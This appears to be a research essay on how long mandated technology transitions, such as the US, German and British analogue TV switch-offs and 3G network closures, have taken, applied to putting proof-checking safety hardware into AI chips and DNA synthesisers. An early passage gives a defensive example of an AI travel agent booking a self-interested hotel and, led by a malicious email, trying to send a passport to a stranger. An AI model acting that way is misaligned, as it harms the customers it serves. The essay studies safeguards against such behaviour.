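# How long mandated technology transitions have taken, and what that implies for proof-checking hardware

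## The question and how completion is measured

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed safety component that would let a dangerous machine act only after verifying a mathematical proof that the action meets a formal safety rule. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes putting such components in the graphics chips (GPUs) that train and run AI, in DNA synthesisers, which make strands of DNA to order, and in drones and biological laboratories. Society would agree on safety standards, and the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that its machines refuse any code without a proof of compliance. Theaim is a process like drug approval, but with an automatic check instead of an expert panel. A few months later, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) added that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people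 can) should be illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds.

The proposal is a mandated transition, in which a government or a dominant industry body requires people to replace or modify equipment, software or standards, or penalises them for not doing so. Past examples include the end of analogue television and the move to chips on payment cards. Tegmark and Omohundro cite forecasts that put AGI as near as 2027 or 2032, and they answer the objection that automating the proofs might take decades, but they do not estimate how long it would take to get the component into the machines. Past mandates are probably the best guide to that, provided we measure them all in the same way.

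### What the component would do

Suppose a laboratory wants its synthesiser to make a certain sequence, and a rule permits only sequences on an approved list. The person or AI placing the order sends a proof that the order complies. A secure component that controls the synthesiser holds the rule and a small program that checks the proof line by line. The synthesiser starts only if every step follows. Tegmark and Omohundro call the component a "provable contract" and the machine it controls "provably compliant hardware". A GPU of this kind would run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof of its own compliance. Sensors would monitor for tampering, and the component would erase its cryptographic keys if someone tried to open it.

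All this depends on proofs being quick and simple to check, even when finding them takes an enormous search. The paper cites a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python. The machine's owner therefore doesn't need to trust, or even understand, the AI that found the proof.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops the same idea in software. Its "Airlock" is a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools and runs a tool only when the request comes with a valid proof. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI tries to book a partner hotel that lacks the required rating and then, prompted by a malicious email, tries to send a passport to a stranger. Both requests fail because the statements to prove are false, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the self-interest or the trick. But the parties to such a contract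 choose to sign it, and nobody has to modify machines already in service. Ciliberto and colleagues also argue that AI is removing the labor of writing specifications and proofs by hand. If they are right, the mathematics will take less work and the hardware will become the slow part. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, similarly call replacing today's insecure hardware "a much larger project" than replacing its software.

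Whether anyone can build the component is a separate dispute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) made the idea part of a wider family of approaches. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that strong proofs about physical machines such as synthesisers and drones will arrive soon. The nearest chip design is probably in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which puts a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and adds a "guarantee processor" that can enforce rules on what the chip does. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, a sceptic bet that nobody would produce a provably unpickable mechanical lock, a much simpler device than a GPU, by the end of 2026. The person who took the other side later put the odds of success below 10 percent, because six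 months had passed without a relevant project starting.

### Why the last machines matter

In most mandated transitions, a few late adopters do limited harm. A shop that still swipes cards years after the deadline loses some money to fraud. But when the mandate is for a safety component, an attacker would look for the hardware that lacks it. Tegmark and Omohundro quote a lock-picker's maxim about the weakest link, and they note that people with bad intentions can now run open AI models on "whatever hardware they can get access to". After a mandate, they could still use legacy hardware, meaning equipment that predates the requirement and lacks the component.

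The plan puts guards at several stages. In its bioterrorism scenario, the GPU will not run the uncertified program, the synthesiser will not make the sequence and the drone will not fly. But if only 90 percent of machines at each of these three stages had the component, they might well protect less than complete coverage at one stage, because an attacker needs just one old GPU, one old synthesiser and one old drone. An attacker who picked machines at random would get through one time in a thousand, but attackers do not pick at random.

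*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes a more relaxed view, for chips with a simpler feature that lets them attest to what they have been running. It accepts that older chips will stay in service ungoverned for a substantial period, but holds that governing new chips is sufficient because the ungoverned share shrinks as they spread. Its precedents are the phase-outs of leaded petrol and of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer. These fit part of the problem. Lead and CFCs do harm roughly in proportion to the amount released, so a half-complete phase-out has done roughly half the good. The same reasoning might hold for training the very largest models, which takes huge numbers of recent chips. It does not hold for DNA synthesis, where even a single holdout (an owner or class of equipment still on the old technology after the deadline) could be too many.

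### Five dates

Measuring how long a transition took requires stating when it started and finished. Five dates are enough to describe nearly any case. The right-hand column of the table gives these dates for an invented country that requires a new brake controller in each of its 100,000 lifts.

| Date | Meaning | Lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The body with the power to require the change commits itself to it | 2000 |
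| First deadline | The compliance date in the original order, before any postponement | 2005 |
| Half adopted | Half of the installed base, meaning all units in use at that moment, complies | 2006 |
| 90 percent adopted | Nine tenths of the installed base complies | 2009 |
| Old system retired | The last old unit goes, or the service or standard it depends on ends | 2015 |

The firm that makes the controllers advertises a three-year transition, counting from 50 to 90 percent adoption. The ministry recalls planning for five years. A safety inspector, who cares about when the last old brake is retired, counts fifteen years from the decision to 2015. All three are factually correct, but they measure different things. Completion time is the number of years from the decision to either a stated level of adoption or the retirement of the old system. Here it is nine years by the first measure and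 fifteen by the second, and the second is the relevant one for a component that has to be everywhere.

Disputes about the speed of transitions have depended on how completion is measured. Sovacool (2016), in *How long will it take?*, contrasted the mainstream view that energy transitions take decades or centuries with recent cases that seemed much quicker. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that the two sets of cases were measured differently. One of their objections concerns sales figures. After regulators required catalytic converters, every new car had one within a year, but converters took 10 years to reach 80 percent of the American fleet and 20 years to reach 98 percent. In Brazil, cars that run on either petrol or ethanol made up about 90 percent of sales in 2009 but only 40 percent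 of registered cars in 2010. The installed base changes more slowly than sales because it also includes earlier purchases.

Their other complaint concerns thresholds. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, and the standard version is the logistic function, in which the share of adopters at time *t* is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date of half adoption and *k* sets the speed. On this curve the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes (ln 81)/k years, or 4.4/k, and the climb from 1 to 50 percent takes (ln 99)/k, or 4.6/k. Grubler and colleagues treat these two as equal, which is close enough. They also say that Sovacool halved his transition times by stopping the clock at 25 percent instead of 50. That looks too strong on their own curve, where reaching 25 percent from 1 percent takes about three quarters of the time needed to reach 50; only straight-line growth would give a half.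 The direction of the complaint is right all the same. Modellers face the choice too: *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) counts a transition as over once production and capacity settle within 5 percent of their final values, and acknowledges that a looser threshold would make it look shorter.

The same formula roughly estimates how long the tail lasts. If the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes ten years, getting from 90 to 99 percent takes another five and a half, and from 99 to 99.9 percent a further five or so. Each tenfold cut in the number of holdouts therefore adds about half the time of the main climb. The curve is a useful default, though real mandates can depart from it because they are often meant to eliminate the tail.

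Completion times counted from the decision to mandate a technology also exclude its earlier development. Grubler and colleagues cite a study of 16 energy technologies in which the formative phase, the years of experiment before a product takes off, lasted 22 years on average. A regulator who orders people to buy an existing product skips that phase. Proof-checking hardware is not yet available, so the time needed to invent it has to be added to completion times from past mandates.

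### Ways of changing a machine and of enforcing the change

Owners can comply by replacement or by retrofit. Replacement means scrapping the old unit and buying a new one. Left alone, it goes at the pace of service life, the time a unit stays in use before its owner retires it. For AI chips, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new chips take longer still to displace older ones. A retrofit adds a part to existing equipment so that it complies. Owners don't have to wait for equipment to wear out, but someone has to reach every machine, and the part has to fit. For proof-checking hardware, the part also has to be impossible to bypass, which is harder to guarantee for an add-on than for a built-in part. Dual running, the operation of old and new technologies side by side, is a way to get through the transition without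 cutting anyone off. The fifth date cannot arrive until dual running ends, and because dual running spares people a crisis, it also removes much of their reason to hurry.

The bluntest enforcement tool is a hard cutoff, a date on which the old technology stops working for everyone, as when a broadcaster switches off a transmitter. A cutoff can create stranded devices, which still work but are useless because a network or standard they depended on is gone. A liability shift makes the party that has not upgraded pay for losses the upgrade would have prevented. A procurement rule requires a government or large buyer to purchase only compliant products. A sales ban stops manufacturers from selling new noncompliant units but does not affect existing ones. Penalties, such as fines or the loss of a licence, fall on owners who miss the deadline, while subsidies cover part of owners' upgrade costs.

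The mandate that Tegmark and Omohundro describe applies to hardware providers, so it most resembles a sales ban. They also suggest something close to a hard cutoff, in which GPUs would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running and a regulator could stop issuing the tokens. That would work only on machines built to need the tokens, so older GPUs in private hands would keep running.

### Kinds of evidence, and the cases that go missing

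Evidence about past transitions comes in several forms, and each has a characteristic flaw.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Shut-off records | Exact about the date, but often not about how many people still relied on the old system |
| Readiness surveys | Owners grade themselves, and have reasons to be generous |
| Adoption curves | The result depends on the denominator: devices, users, transactions or traffic |
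| Audits | They cover one programme at a time, and trouble attracts auditors |
| Compliance data | Owners who never registered a machine do not appear |
| Service-life models | The assumed lifetime largely fixes the answer |
| Comparisons across mandates | There are few cases, and they differ in many ways at once |
| Forward plans | Nothing has happened yet |

The well-known cases are also not a random sample of the mandates that governments and industry bodies have issued. Grubler and colleagues repeat a warning from Everett Rogers, who pioneered the study of how innovations spread, that researchers mostly describe successes and leave failures largely undocumented. Their example is household cooking fuel, which changed quickly in China and Indonesia but had not changed comparably in India despite numerous programmes. This bias is probably worse for mandates than for most subjects. When a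 government quietly drops a requirement, it holds no switch-off ceremony and publishes no final compliance report, and the officials who knew the details move to other work.

Leaving out abandoned mandates probably makes mandates look quicker and more certain than they are. Suppose governments issue ten, finish six in an average of eight years and abandon four. A historian who finds only the six will report that mandates take eight years on average, which is true only of those that finish, and will miss the 40 percent chance that a new one never will. Leaving out transitions still under way causes a milder version of the same error because it favours the fast cases, so it is sensible to count each as taking "at least" its present age. Some bias runs the other way, since notorious delays attract attention and some of the best-documented cases are those that went badly. Nobody seems to keep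 a register of abandoned mandates, and without one we can tell how long completed transitions took but not how likely a new one is to be completed.

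## Shut-off records from analogue television

The end of analogue television was a nearly pure hard cutoff. An old set with an antenna can decode only an analogue signal, so it becomes useless once the station turns off its analogue transmitter, unless its owner has bought a converter box or subscribed to cable or satellite. Regulators could therefore act on the stations instead of having to find the sets. At the start of 2009 the United States still had around 70 million antenna-fed analogue sets but fewer than 1,800 full-power stations, and every station needed a government licence. Even so, twelve years passed between the law that first set an end date and the last full-power analogue broadcast, and some of the smallest stations continued for another twelve.

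### An end date with an exception

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, began looking into better television in 1987 and adopted a digital standard in December 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC gave some 1,600 stations a second channel in 1997 so that they could broadcast in both analogue and digital. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 set 31 December 2006 as the date for stations to end this dual broadcasting and return one channel, for auction or for police and fire radio. But the Act also let a station keep its analogue channel if at least 15 percent of households in its market could not receive digital television.

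The deadline therefore depended on the same viewers and broadcasters it was meant to push into switching. Viewers had little reason to buy an expensive digital set while analogue broadcasts continued, and networks had little reason to make digital programmes for viewers without digital sets. *Telecommunications* (2002), a progress review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports a survey in which 40 percent of respondents had never heard of the transition. All commercial stations had to be broadcasting digitally by May 2002, but only about 43 percent were by October. The FCC granted 772 extensions, then 535 second extensions and 104 third ones. GAO thought many markets would miss the 85 percent mark in 2006, and the FCC had not yet decided how to count households towards it.

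In August 2002 the FCC moved to require digital tuners in new televisions. TV Technology's *FCC advances DTV tuner deadline* reports that half of new sets of 36 inches or more needed a digital tuner from July 2004, mid-size sets followed in stages, and every new set needed one from March 2007. This amounted to a sales ban on analogue-only sets. About half of households owned a digital television by the end of 2007.

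Congress then dropped the 85 percent test. The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, signed in February 2006, required full-power analogue broadcasting to end on 17 February 2009, regardless of how many viewers were ready.

### Coupons, a trial and a waiting list

The same law subsidised converter boxes, which cost $40 to $70. From January 2008 any household could request two $40 coupons from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, and had 90 days to use them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* reports that the law capped the total value of coupons at $1.34 billion. That is enough for 33.5 million boxes, fewer than half the number of sets that needed one. Congress presumably expected people to throw old sets away or leave coupons unused.

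The FCC first tried a shut-off in Wilmington, North Carolina, where most stations went digital for good on 8 September 2008. About 14,000 of the area's 180,000 households relied on antennas. Over the next five days the FCC took 1,828 calls, only 5 percent of which came from people who didn't know about the switch. About 23 percent concerned antennas and reception, and 18 percent concerned converter boxes. Another 30 percent came from people outside the area who could no longer pick up Wilmington's NBC station. A weak signal that gives a fuzzy picture in analogue gives none in digital, so some viewers who had bought everything they needed still had a blank screen. The publicity had worked, but getting the equipment to work was harder, and officials began urging people to plug in their boxes early and test them.

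Demand for coupons rose sharply in late 2008, and NTIA reached its ceiling on 4 January 2009. New requests went onto a waiting list and were filled only as other households' coupons expired. Gomez (2009), in *Testimony of Acting Assistant Secretary Gomez on the Digital Television Transition*, told Congress that the list peaked at 4.2 million coupons on 5 March. Roughly two million households were waiting for them. On the day of the original deadline, a further 14 million valid coupons were unused.

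On 8 January the incoming Obama administration asked Congress for a postponement. The Congressional Record's *DTV Delay Act* (2009) records the House debate. Representative Boucher of Virginia, who moved the bill, said that 6.5 million households would lose television in February, and that he and others had originally wanted about $2.3 billion for coupons. Representative Barton of Texas, who had chaired the committee when it chose the February date, put the number of unready households at about 800,000 and argued that some people would be unready on any date. He said of his own preparations, "I just haven't got around to it." The bill failed at its first House vote, which required two thirds, and passed on 4 February. The President signed it on 11 February, six days before the deadline, which moved to 12 June. A separate stimulus law added $650 million, which let NTIA clear the waiting list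 by 21 March.

### What the 116 days bought

The audience-measurement company Nielsen tracked households that were "completely unready", meaning they relied on an antenna and had neither a digital set nor a converter box. Nielsen checked homes where it already had meters, so it did not rely on owners' own reports. Most of the counts below come from Nielsen's *800000 homes have upgraded to DTV since June 12 transition* (2009). The January 2008 figure comes from a presentation by CAB, a cable advertising body. The August figure comes from Advanced Television's *DTV adoption now 99%+ in US* (2009), and the October figure comes from Sewall (2009), in *The Switch from Analog to Digital TV*.

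| Date | Households unready | In millions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 10.5% | 11.9 |
| 18 January 2009 | 5.7% | 6.5 |
| 15 February 2009, two days before the original date | 4.4% | just over 5 |
| 7 June 2009, five days before the shut-off | 2.5% | 2.8 |
| 14 June 2009 | 2.2% | 2.5 |
| 28 June 2009 | 1.5% | 1.7 |
| 30 August 2009 | 0.6% | 0.7 |
| 4 October 2009 | 0.5% | about 0.6 |

Advanced Television's *2.8m US homes not ready for switchover* (2009) reported a Nielsen executive's claim in June that the number of unready US homes had halved since the postponement, from 5.8 million to 2.8 million. The 5.8 million seems to be the count from 1 February, when people still expected the February date to hold or were only starting to doubt it. GAO's *Department of Commerce, National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2009) cites a Nielsen figure of more than 5 million for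 18 February. The number fell by about 43 percent between then and June.

It is less clear how much of that drop the delay caused, because households were already getting ready before it. In the four weeks before 15 February, about 6 percent of the remaining unready households got ready each week. During the sixteen weeks of the delay, the rate fell to about 3.5 percent. It was no higher after NTIA had cleared the waiting list, so a shortage of coupons can't explain much of the slowdown. Then the stations switched off, and in the three weeks from 7 June the rate jumped to about 16 percent a week. These households were among the hardest to reach, and losing the picture got them to act faster than months of advertising had. Before the shut-off, Next TV's *Nielsen* reported that Nielsen expected most of the remaining homes to act once the stations switched off.

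If Congress had kept the February date and viewers had reacted as they later did in June, the 5 million households would have fallen to 2.8 million in three or four weeks. By that estimate, the delay spared a little over two million households a few weeks without television. A February shut-off might have gone worse than that, because the coupon fund was empty and Boucher described the FCC's call centres as understaffed. But Congress could have provided more money without moving the date, and the outgoing Commerce Secretary had asked it for $250 million instead of a delay. Because of the delay, broadcasters paid to run two transmitters for four more months, and many police and fire services waited longer for their frequencies.

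About 790 stations, or 45 percent of the total, had switched early by June. Gomez counted 220 that had gone digital before 17 February and 417 that did so on the day itself. Gomez said that the February switch appeared to have gone relatively smoothly. This is only weak evidence that the whole country could have coped, because the early stations chose to switch and were mostly in smaller markets. Where all four major networks' stations wanted to end analogue broadcasts, the FCC made at least one keep an analogue signal with local news and emergency information. Few viewers in these places lost all service, so the February switch did not test what would have happened if many had.

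On 7 June, 4.6 percent of households in Nielsen's under-35 group were unready, against 1.3 percent in the over-55 group. The unready share was 5.1 percent for African American households, 4.3 percent for Hispanic ones and 1.9 percent for white ones. Sewall adds that unready homes tended to have lower incomes. Officials had worried more about other groups. Older households may have been readier because the campaigns aimed at them worked, or because people who watch a lot of television prepare sooner. Nearly three quarters of the unready homes that became ready by the end of August did so with a converter box.

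Counts of unready homes are only a rough guide to harm. Sewall found that unready sets, many in spare bedrooms and kitchens, were on for 1.5 hours a day, compared with 5.1 hours for ready ones. Nearly 60 percent of the unready sets went unwatched in the week before the shut-off. Some households counted as ready still lost channels. The FCC's help line received more than 900,000 calls between 8 and 15 June, many about reception, and the FCC predicted that 401 stations' digital signals would miss at least 2 percent of the people their analogue signals had covered.

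### The stations that Congress exempted

The June 2009 date applied only to full-power stations. Congress exempted low-power stations, which serve small areas, and translators, which relay a bigger station's signal into valleys and remote towns. This made sense for stations with little money, but it gave some viewers a reason not to switch to digital. The Media Leader's *America turns off analogue TV signal* (2009) reports Nielsen's explanation that some homes were unready after the shut-off because they could still receive analogue signals from translators or from stations across the Mexican and Canadian borders. The exemption also conflicted with the coupon programme. Many converter boxes blocked analogue signals, so a household that had done as the government asked could lose its local low-power station. The low-power stations' trade association sued to stop the sale of such boxes, but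 it lost the case.

The FCC set these stations a deadline of 1 September 2015. About four months before that date, it postponed the deadline to July 2021 because an auction of television frequencies was about to force many full-power stations to change channels, according to TV Technology's *It’s ‘Go Digital or Go Dark’ Time for LPTVs*. Shortly before the final date of 13 July, the broadcasters' association NAB warned in *Analog TV Translators and LPTV Stations Must Go Dark on July 13* (2021) that more than 1,000 low-power stations and translators had neither converted nor applied for a permit to do so. The penalty was automatic loss of the licence. The FCC still granted Alaska a waiver for 15 translators in *State of Alaska Request for Waiver of Section 74.731(m)* (2021). In its *Order and Sixth Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2022), the FCC described the low-power transition as complete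 and deleted its analogue rules.

These small transmitters are probably a better guide than the big stations for anyone planning to put proof-checking hardware into every dangerous machine. They were scattered and cheap to run, and their owners had little to gain from converting. Although the FCC had a licence on file for each of them and could cancel it, the last ones kept broadcasting in analogue for twelve years after the main shut-off. Nobody has a comparable list of old graphics chips or DNA synthesisers.

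### Switching one region at a time

Germany and the United Kingdom switched in stages rather than nationwide on one day. The table compares how long they and the United States took from the decision to the end of analogue broadcasts.

| Switchover | Decision | First deadline | Analogue off | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full-power stations | 1997 | December 2006 | June 2009 | 12 |
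| Berlin | February 2002 | August 2003 | August 2003 | 1.5 |
| Germany as a whole | 1998 | 2010 | End of 2008 | about 10 |
| United Kingdom | September 2005 | 2012 | October 2012 | 7 |

The ranking depends heavily on what counts as the decision. The American law of 1997 set a date, but its exception was so broad that the date was almost optional. Measured from February 2006, when the unconditional date became law, the American transition took three years and four months, less than half the British time. Britain made its decision when two thirds of households already had digital television.

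Berlin switched very quickly, in favourable circumstances. The number of German households relying on antennas had been falling for years, and broadcasters were wondering whether transmitters were still worth the money. ITU's *Case studies on migration from Analogue to DTTB of Germany* (2009), which draws on a review by Berlin's media regulator, says the regulator asked broadcasters in 2002 to choose between giving up on antenna viewers in the medium term and switching at short notice. They signed an agreement on 13 February 2002. Digital broadcasts began that autumn, the national commercial channels left analogue on 28 February 2003, and the public channels followed in August.

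Berlin ran analogue and digital television side by side for about ten months. Goldstein (2004), in *Telecommunications*, told Congress that the city lacked the frequencies for a longer overlap and that broadcasters disliked paying for one. Officials also thought that a near and certain shut-off date would make people buy set-top boxes. Only about 160,000 households relied solely on antennas, the land was flat, and most homes in the city had cable. The regulator and the welfare office gave free boxes to some 6,000 poor households, and the regulator covered about a third of the commercial broadcasters' transmission costs for five years. In return, the broadcasters promised to stay on air digitally for those five years, so viewers knew that a box would not soon become useless.

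Other German regions copied Berlin once they saw that the expected protests had not happened. The only national plan was a recommended date of 2010, but the last public analogue transmitter closed at the end of 2008. The transition was fast partly because public broadcasters no longer had to supply every area with at least 100 viewers, and instead had to cover only 90 to 95 percent of households. Some commercial channels never returned to the air outside the cities.

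Britain allowed more time. The National Audit Office's *Preparations for Digital Switchover* (2008) records the government's decision of September 2005 to replace analogue region by region between 2008 and 2012. Copeland in Cumbria, with about 25,000 households, switched first, ahead of that schedule, in October and November 2007. The Scottish Borders followed a year later with 52,000, according to the Communications Consumer Panel, and London, with nearly five million homes, did not switch until 2012. An early mistake would therefore have affected only as many people as live in a small town, and the organisers would have had years to correct it. The Americans could also learn from an early switch in Wilmington, but they had only five months to apply the lessons before the original national date.

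Britain set aside £603 million to help the viewers most likely to struggle with the switch. In Copeland fewer people than expected took the help, and research for the BBC, which ran the scheme, found that many saw it as an expensive way to go digital. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Eighth Report* calculated that the same take-up nationwide would leave up to £250 million unspent. In 2008, with four years to go, the country still had 3.75 million households without digital television and 26 million unconverted sets. The programme nevertheless finished on time. The last transmitters closed in Northern Ireland on 24 October 2012, according to the UK government's *On time and under budget, an all-digital UK* (2012), and the scheme had by then helped more than 1.3 million people. The BBC's *Full Financial Statements 2012/13* give an underspend of more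 than £400 million. Neither the British nor the American government forecast demand well, since fewer people than expected used the British scheme and the American one ran out of coupons.

### Would an earlier date have worked?

Shut-off records date the end of a transition almost to the day. Berlin's is a partial exception, because Goldstein gives 8 August 2003 and the regulator gives 4 August. The regulator's date is surely right, since 4 August was a Monday and DW's *Berlin's TV Goes Digital* reported that screens went blank on a Monday morning. If somebody is also surveying homes, as Nielsen was, the record includes a good count of the people cut off. Berlin had no count as careful. DW quoted the regulator's spokeswoman as saying that about 150,000 of 170,000 antenna households had bought boxes in time, but Goldstein heard that between a third and a half of such households had moved to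 cable or satellite instead. Both figures can't be true of the same homes, and the 150,000 probably includes boxes that cable subscribers bought for a second set.

Shut-off records cannot show what would have happened on a date that nobody tried. Barton argued in 2009 that the old 85 percent test would already have ended analogue television, because 95 percent of households could by then receive digital signals. Nielsen's counts seem to support him, since only 10.5 percent of homes were completely unready in January 2008. But Nielsen treated every cable home as ready. Under the 1997 law, a cable home without its own digital equipment counted only if its cable company carried all the local digital stations, and GAO had found cable companies reluctant to do that. A market could therefore have stayed below 85 percent on the legal definition for years while nearly everyone in it was ready in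 practice.

An American shut-off in January 2008 would have left nearly 12 million households without television before any coupons for converter boxes had arrived. They might have recovered as fast as the 2.8 million households did in June 2009, but only if shops had enough boxes. As late as December 2008, NTIA was warning that demand from coupon holders could exceed supply by about 2.5 million boxes.

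## Shut-off records from cellular networks

When a mobile phone network closes, a burglar alarm or a lift's emergency telephone can stop working without anyone noticing until there is a burglary or a breakdown. Viewers who lost analogue television noticed at once, and most soon made the switch. The network's operator usually picks the closing date, because it wants the radio frequencies for a newer service. These closures still count as mandated transitions, since a company that owns the only network a device can use has about as much power over that device as a government would.

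### Modems in long-lived machines

A machine connects to the network through its modem, which manufacturers often solder in or tie to the machine's software, so the owner can't swap it when the network changes. Australian surveying firms, for example, normally replace their field controllers, which cost around A$15,000 each, over about ten years. According to the Australian Senate's *Interim Report* (2024) on the end of 3G, surveyors told a parliamentary committee that the modem was the problem but that they had to buy whole new controllers, all within one year's budget.

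Many owners don't know that their device contains a modem. The alarm company or carmaker often holds the contract with the operator, so the operator has no name or address for the person who depends on the device. Manufacturers also have little reason to pay for a modem that will last. An analyst quoted in Consumer Reports' *3G Wireless Network Shutdown Means Your Car May Lose Automatic Crash Notification* said that carmakers had been installing the cheapest modems they could find. After 2G ended, GM (2023) told dealers not to replace units that had lost service, explaining that "the module is not broken."

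### The American analogue sunset of 2008

In the early 1980s the FCC required all carriers to use one analogue standard, so that a phone would work in any city and with either of the two local carriers. In August 2002 it decided to drop the rule after a five-year transition, mainly for the sake of people with hearing disabilities and people who kept an old phone only for emergencies (Federal Register, 2002). From 18 February 2008 carriers could switch analogue off, but they didn't have to.

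Alarm companies also turned out to have a large problem. The FCC's *The Analog Cellular Sunset and Who Is Affected* gives the industry's figure of about one million analogue alarm radios among 26 million alarm systems. Installers generally kept fitting analogue radios until spring 2006, more than three years after the FCC's decision and less than two years before the cutoff.

The alarm industry asked the FCC for two more years and, when that failed, for nine more months in smaller metropolitan areas. The FCC refused both requests. According to Security Sales & Integration's *FCC Denies AMPS Extension; Upholds ‘Sunset’ Date*, the industry had 950,000 radios left to replace in 2007 and time for only about 400,000. At that pace, replacing the other 550,000 would have taken roughly eleven more months. TV Tech's *Analog Cell Phone Sunset Date Affirmed* reported that the FCC found enough time and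 equipment to replace every analogue radio that served as an alarm's primary link. That finding did not cover radios used only as backups, so the two sides were partly arguing about different totals.

The industry's total of 950,000 may also have been out of date. ABC News' *Last Call* traced a figure of just under one million to a survey from around 2005. If the 950,000 was current in 2007, installers had made almost no net progress since that survey.

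OnStar, GM's in-car emergency service, ended analogue service seven weeks before the FCC's date. WardsAuto reported that 1.5 million vehicles could take a digital upgrade but 500,000 in the United States and Canada could not. OnStar apologised to those owners and offered them a free year's subscription if they bought or leased a newer GM vehicle.

### The 3G closures of 2022

Carriers, not the FCC, set the 3G shut-off dates. AT&T gave at least three years' notice and began closing its network on 22 February 2022. T-Mobile delayed closing the old Sprint network from January to March, which gave its partner Dish more time to move customers, according to RCR Wireless' *T-Mobile US delays CDMA network shutdown by three months*. Verizon first planned to finish in 2019, then moved the date to the end of 2020 and later to the end of 2022.

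The alarm industry's communications committee, AICC, estimated that 6 million alarm systems had 3G radios in December 2020. Installers had replaced about 4 million of them by the week AT&T shut down its 3G network, despite the pandemic and a chip shortage, according to AICC's *AT&T 3G Sunset Update* (2022). The remaining systems, roughly 2 million, included 500,000 to 600,000 medical alert systems for older people, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T says alarm industry trying to slam brakes on its 3G shutdown*. AICC asked the FCC to make AT&T wait until 31 December 2022. At the average pace of the previous fourteen months, replacing the rest would have taken about seven more months, so AICC's request for ten months looks reasonable even if the last customers were the slowest.

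The FCC never ruled on the request. Its commissioners couldn't agree, and the Senate had not confirmed a fifth member to break the deadlock. AT&T said the FCC had no authority to intervene. The FCC's chair instead helped broker a deal that let some devices move to T-Mobile's 3G network until July. AICC thought this might save several hundred thousand alarms, but alarm companies had to arrange it themselves, and it worked only with certain SIM cards in places T-Mobile covered. AICC wanted at least 60 days just to work out how to use it, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Unlikely to Delay AT&T 3G Sunset* (2022).

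Millions of cars were at risk of losing the ability to call for help automatically after a crash. Some carmakers could fix this with software. Hyundai and its Genesis brand cut off about 22,000 cars, while Capital One's *3G Network Shutdowns Will Cause Many Used Cars to Drop Features* reports that 674,000 were getting a free software update. Honda could send its update only over AT&T's network and could not deliver it once the 3G signal was gone. Owners who had missed it faced a bill of up to $900 for new hardware. Many Toyota, Lexus and Nissan owners had no fix available, even a paid one.

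### Australia's 3G closure of 2024

Telstra, an Australian operator, announced in October 2019 that it would end 3G in 2024. In May 2024 it postponed the shut-off to 31 August. A Senate committee then pressed for more time, and Telstra and its rival Optus moved their shut-offs to 28 October. The third operator, TPG, had already finished its shut-off in January.

Despite nearly five years' notice, which should have been enough for phones, officials and operators learned only in 2023 that some phones that made ordinary calls over 4G still needed 3G to call Triple Zero, the emergency number. After the closure such a phone would seem to work normally, and its owner had no way to test it. The scale of the problem became clear only in February 2024, and the government thought more than 300,000 phones might be affected. That September the communications minister directed the telecoms regulator to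 make operators find these phones, warn their owners and then block the phones, even if they otherwise worked. This in effect added a second hard cutoff, so that people would learn their phones couldn't reach Triple Zero before they had an emergency.

Devices other than phones received less attention. In July 2024 operators counted nearly 900,000 devices that the closure would affect, and close to half a million of them were not phones. A consumer group estimated that about 200,000 medical alert devices relied on 3G. Nobody gave the committee a figure for lift telephones. Officials had contacted the lift industry only that week, less than six weeks before the planned closure.

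The Australian Senate committee's 2025 final report concluded that the closure "can, and should, have been managed better" and that the last postponement had been too short. It criticised the operators for taking no strong action on devices other than phones until 2023. Farmers described dropped calls and lost signal, while Telstra said it had found no escalated complaint from a customer who had lost coverage inside its mapped area. Both accounts could be partly right, because some farms had relied on 3G beyond that area, often using boosters, and Telstra did not count a dropped call as lost coverage.

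Faults with emergency calls were still emerging in 2026. iTnews' *Samsung* reported that Samsung had updated 1.6 million phones, but that another 98,000 that needed the fix were still connecting to Australian networks. These phones could reach Triple Zero through Telstra and Optus, which suggests that the problem was on TPG's network.

Samsung gave this evidence to a Senate inquiry into a different failure, an Optus outage in September 2025 that blocked hundreds of emergency calls. Independent Australia attributes the outage to a firewall upgrade, so it shouldn't count against the 3G closure. The two are still loosely connected. Kerry Schott, the independent reviewer, told the inquiry that the emergency-call system had not kept pace with the move away from 2G and 3G, according to Lynch (2026), in *CommsDay Story of the Week*.

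### Meters and cars in Britain and Europe

Britain's mobile operators confirmed in December 2021 that they intended to switch off 2G and 3G by 2033. About 24 million smart meters need new connections by then, according to ISPreview's *DCC and Vodafone begin UK trial of new 4G energy smart meter* (2025). A meter sends its readings through a communications hub. In second-generation meters the hub is a separate part, so an engineer can replace it with a 4G one. In first-generation meters the hub and the meter are a single unit, so the engineer has to replace both (Ofgem, *4G Communications Hub only exchange site visits*). There was no arrangement to fund visits that replaced only the hub until February 2024, when the government said that DCC, the company that runs the meters' data network, would fund them centrally.

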